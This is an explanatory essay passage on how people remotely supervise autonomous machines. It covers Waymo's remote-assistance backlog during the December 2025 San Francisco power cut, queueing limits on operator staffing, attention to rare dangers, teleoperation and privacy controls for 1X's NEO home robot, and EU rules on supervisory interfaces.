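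A person can supervise more robots by commanding them in groups. OFFSET, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tried this with swarms of flying and ground robots at army training sites. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one team's commander, who used a VR interface. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions. The exercises tested a whole system, so they don't show how much the VR display helped. A swarm mission can succeed even if a few robots fail unnoticed, but a robotaxi that fails unnoticed may have a passenger inside.

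### Why the average misleads

The fan-out formula assumes that requests are spread evenly. Suppose instead that 100 cars ask for help at the same moment, five agents are on duty, and each request takes 30 seconds. The agents work through the requests in 20 rounds of five, so the last car gets its answer after 20 × 30 = 600 seconds, or ten minutes. The average car waits a little over five minutes, and only 15 cars get an answer in less than two minutes.

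A smaller overload can cause equally long delays if it lasts. The same five agents can answer ten requests a minute. If 14 requests arrive every minute for 55 minutes, the backlog grows by four a minute and reaches 220, so a new request would wait 22 minutes. Two more agents from the start would have prevented the backlog entirely. (The real queue would grow more slowly, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send further requests and may resolve its own question.)

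### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published within days, described a "concentrated spike" in these requests and a backlog that delayed the answers. Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services.

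| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first traffic lights fail, and the cars cope without notable problems |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests rise well above the usual level, and answers take longer |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up parking and recalling cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

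According to the filing, the cars "wait until their requests are addressed". Although they controlled their own driving throughout, some did not move until a person answered. Waiting is cautious at a single junction, but when many cars waited, some stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Some cars stopped more than once, but several reports, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The count also includes stops with unrelated causes, such as ordinary traffic. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with unlit traffic lights that day, so most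 crossings went well.

The evidence for the surge comes from Waymo, which has not published the number of requests or the waiting times. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company at first also withheld the number of stops. The explanation is still plausible, because it fits the stops and Waymo had little reason to invent a staffing problem. But without the figures for requests and waiting times, nobody outside the company can calculate how many agents would have been enough. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said the agents' location had made no difference.

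San Francisco's emergency dispatchers also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the Voice of San Francisco. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the city's transportation authority (SFCTA), reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and first responders had moved two.

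Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction helps find the fault, but the car's software determined how much the staffing mattered. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith asks whether a car waiting for remote help could keep moving safely, reach a safe resting place, or simply pause. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. A car that pulled over after 30 seconds without an answer would still delay its passenger but would be less likely to block an ambulance.

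### Answering the same question once

Many of the remote agents were answering nearly the same question at different junctions. Waymo has since added a way to mark a region as having a power outage, which gives every car there the same context and reduces the number of requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about failed traffic lights spike.

Marking a region takes one decision however many cars are inside it, so it works much better than extra staff in this kind of emergency. But a mistake would affect every car in the region. If police were directing traffic at one junction, a car that had stopped requesting confirmation would have to recognise this by itself. The system should keep requesting confirmation at junctions that differ from the rest. Marking a region would also be little help in an emergency that required a different decision on every street, such as an earthquake.

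Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and can limit their load by reducing the number of cars in service, adding staff or transferring work to another centre. The equivalent for Waymo would have been to stop accepting new trips as soon as requests rose at 5 pm, rather than 55 minutes later. Waymo's Sam Cooper told the hearing that the company did not immediately cancel trips in progress because it wanted riders to reach their destinations.

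A 2024 California law, AB 1777, requires companies to let first responders reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. Companies must comply by 1 July 2026. The CPUC (2026) also asked Waymo for its procedures for keeping riders safe during disruptions, and Waymo supplied them in May.

Even when people at the scene reach a remote operator quickly, they may still have to move the car themselves. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), a police officer needed about 30 seconds to get into the car and nearly another minute, while in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automated driving and move it. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The oversight interface therefore also includes controls inside the car that a trained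 outsider can use.

### Rare requests and weak attention

Waymo argues that supervision scales because cars request help less often as the software improves. The company says in its letter that requests don't grow in proportion to the distance driven. If each car requests help half as often, the same staff can serve about twice as many cars on an ordinary day.

A company that cuts its remote staff because its robotaxis need help less often can become less prepared for an emergency in which many cars need help at once. Suppose requests halve and the company cuts its remote operators from ten to five. If 100 cars then request help at the same moment, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, the last answer comes after ten minutes instead of five. The company can avoid this by keeping spare staff or making the cars less dependent on remote help.

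People are also more likely to miss events that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched pictures of cluttered objects for a tool. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. People learn that the answer is nearly always "no" and stop searching sooner, much as they learn to ignore frequent false alerts.

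Waymo's agents avoid part of this problem because they don't watch a car for hours. But they may still face it when they answer many requests in a row. If 990 of every 1,000 dark junctions are safe to cross, an agent gets used to approving. At the miss rate in the experiment, the agent would approve three of the ten unsafe crossings. The car might still reject the advice, but the agent's check adds little protection if the car has to catch the agent's mistakes.

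Waymo measures its remote agents by correctness and handling time, checks samples of their work, and retrains them every six months. A high correctness score can hide missed dangers. If 10 of 1,000 crossings were unsafe, an agent who approved them all without looking would be right 99 per cent of the time and very fast. A better test would mix recorded scenes containing a known danger into agents' normal work, without connecting them to a real car, and count how many dangers the agents catch. Waymo already trains agents on recorded events, but this doesn't measure how well they catch dangers in normal work if they know they are being tested.

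Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe together. This would mean testing how the cars perform when assistants are tired, answer slowly or give wrong advice. Outsiders currently have little information for judging this. Senator Markey's office (2026) found a "patchwork of safety practices" across the seven companies and criticised their lack of transparency.

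### When a person takes over NEO

1X's home robot NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026) reported in July that the first robots should reach American homes at the end of 2026 and that operators would control them at first (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). SMARTmania reports in *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* that a factory in California is already making the robots, and that customers outside the United States will have to wait until at least 2027.

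By default, NEO works by itself, using an AI model called Redwood that controls its walking and hand movements together. At first it can do only basic tasks alone, and 1X has blocked all cooking. For a chore that NEO doesn't know, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee in what the company calls Expert Mode. The employee wears a VR headset, sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head, roughly at an adult's eye level, and controls the robot's movements. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, the employee can also hear through the robot. Owners can operate NEO themselves from anywhere with a headset and the mobile app.

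A home robot can be slow and unsteady even when an operator controls it. In an early trial by a journalist, an operator controlled NEO's every movement, and the robot still took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge. It took two minutes to fold one piece of clothing and almost fell over while closing a dishwasher. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes newer hands with touch sensing and force control, but notes that NEO also needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

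1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that remote operators will do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. Each session also produces training data, so the company expects to need operators less over time. Until then, if every owner booked one hour a day, 1,000 robots would need 1,000 operator hours a day, or 125 eight-hour shifts. By comparison, Waymo's 70 agents provide 1,680 hours a day, or about 34 minutes per car, including time spent waiting for requests.

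Booking sessions in advance prevents sudden surges in demand, because 1X can offer an owner another time if too many people want help at once. A session can also begin while the robot is standing still with empty hands, which makes takeover much easier than when the robot is holding a cup.

But in a booked session, the operator helps with a chore and doesn't supervise the robot's own decisions. If NEO is clearing the table by itself and reaches for the full cup, no operator is connected. Somebody at home has to notice and stop it, and they may have bought the robot so that they wouldn't have to watch. That person needs an obvious way to stop NEO and some sign of what it is about to pick up.

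### What the household can permit, see or refuse

Remote robotaxi staff mostly see public streets, but a NEO operator sees inside someone's home. 1X therefore gives the household several controls over the operator.

| What the household controls | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The owner books a time, then lets the operator in by voice or phone | Other people at home may not have agreed |
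| Tasks | The owner chooses which difficult tasks operators may do | A permitted task can still go wrong |
| Places | The owner marks rooms that NEO may not enter | A camera may see in through an open door |
| People | Software blurs people in the operator's picture | Letters and other belongings stay visible |
| Training data | The owner can decline to share data | 1X may have less data from which to improve NEO |

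NEO has light rings where its ears would be, and they change colour while an operator is connected. People in the room can then tell that someone is in control, but not what the operator can see or what the system is recording. The owner's phone could show the same blurred picture that the operator sees. People in the next room can't see the lights, so they might also need a sound when a session starts.

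Ynetnews' *NEO* describes the closed rooms as places the robot may not enter under remote control, while SMARTmania reports that it may not enter them at all. If the ban applies at all times, an owner who keeps operators out of the bathroom also prevents NEO from cleaning it on its own. Separate settings for remote and independent work would avoid this.

Protecting privacy can also make a robot harder to operate safely. If a person's whole body is blurred, the operator can still see where they are, but may not see that a child is reaching towards NEO's hand. Hiding only the face would leave the hands visible but give less privacy. Anyone the software failed to detect would appear unblurred.

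These protections are still largely promises from 1X, and Børnich has acknowledged a remaining risk of security breaches. An outsider who got past the protections could control both the robot and its cameras in someone's home. The household therefore needs a physical way to disconnect the operator, even when the app isn't working. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. This restriction would limit the harm if it applied no matter who was in control.

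### What European law requires of the interface

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires autonomous mobile machines to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that sends information to a person at a distance. The information must give a full and accurate view of how the machine is operating and moving, and alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need intervention. The supervisor may use this function only to stop or start the machine or to bring it to a safe position and state. They must be able to see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or through a display. The machine must not be able to operate while its supervisory function is inactive.

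These rules don't cover ordinary road vehicles, but they could affect a home robot sold in Europe. NEO's Expert Mode does far more than stop, start or make the robot safe, so it would have to meet the rules for remote control instead. When NEO works alone, the rules might still require that someone can receive alerts and see where it is. Giving 1X's staff a permanent view would weaken the household's privacy, but an owner who supervised the robot instead might be asleep or at work.

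Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, which a home robot isn't automatically. The interfaces of high-risk systems must let people understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The design must also help people stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. An amending law in force since July 2026 postponed these duties. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

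Neither law sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum response time. A company could provide a clear picture, a working alert and a stop button for each machine, then assign one person so many machines that most alerts would go unanswered during an emergency. To judge whether such a system provides effective oversight, an inspector would need to test it with many machines sending alerts at once, and with some that go wrong without sending one.
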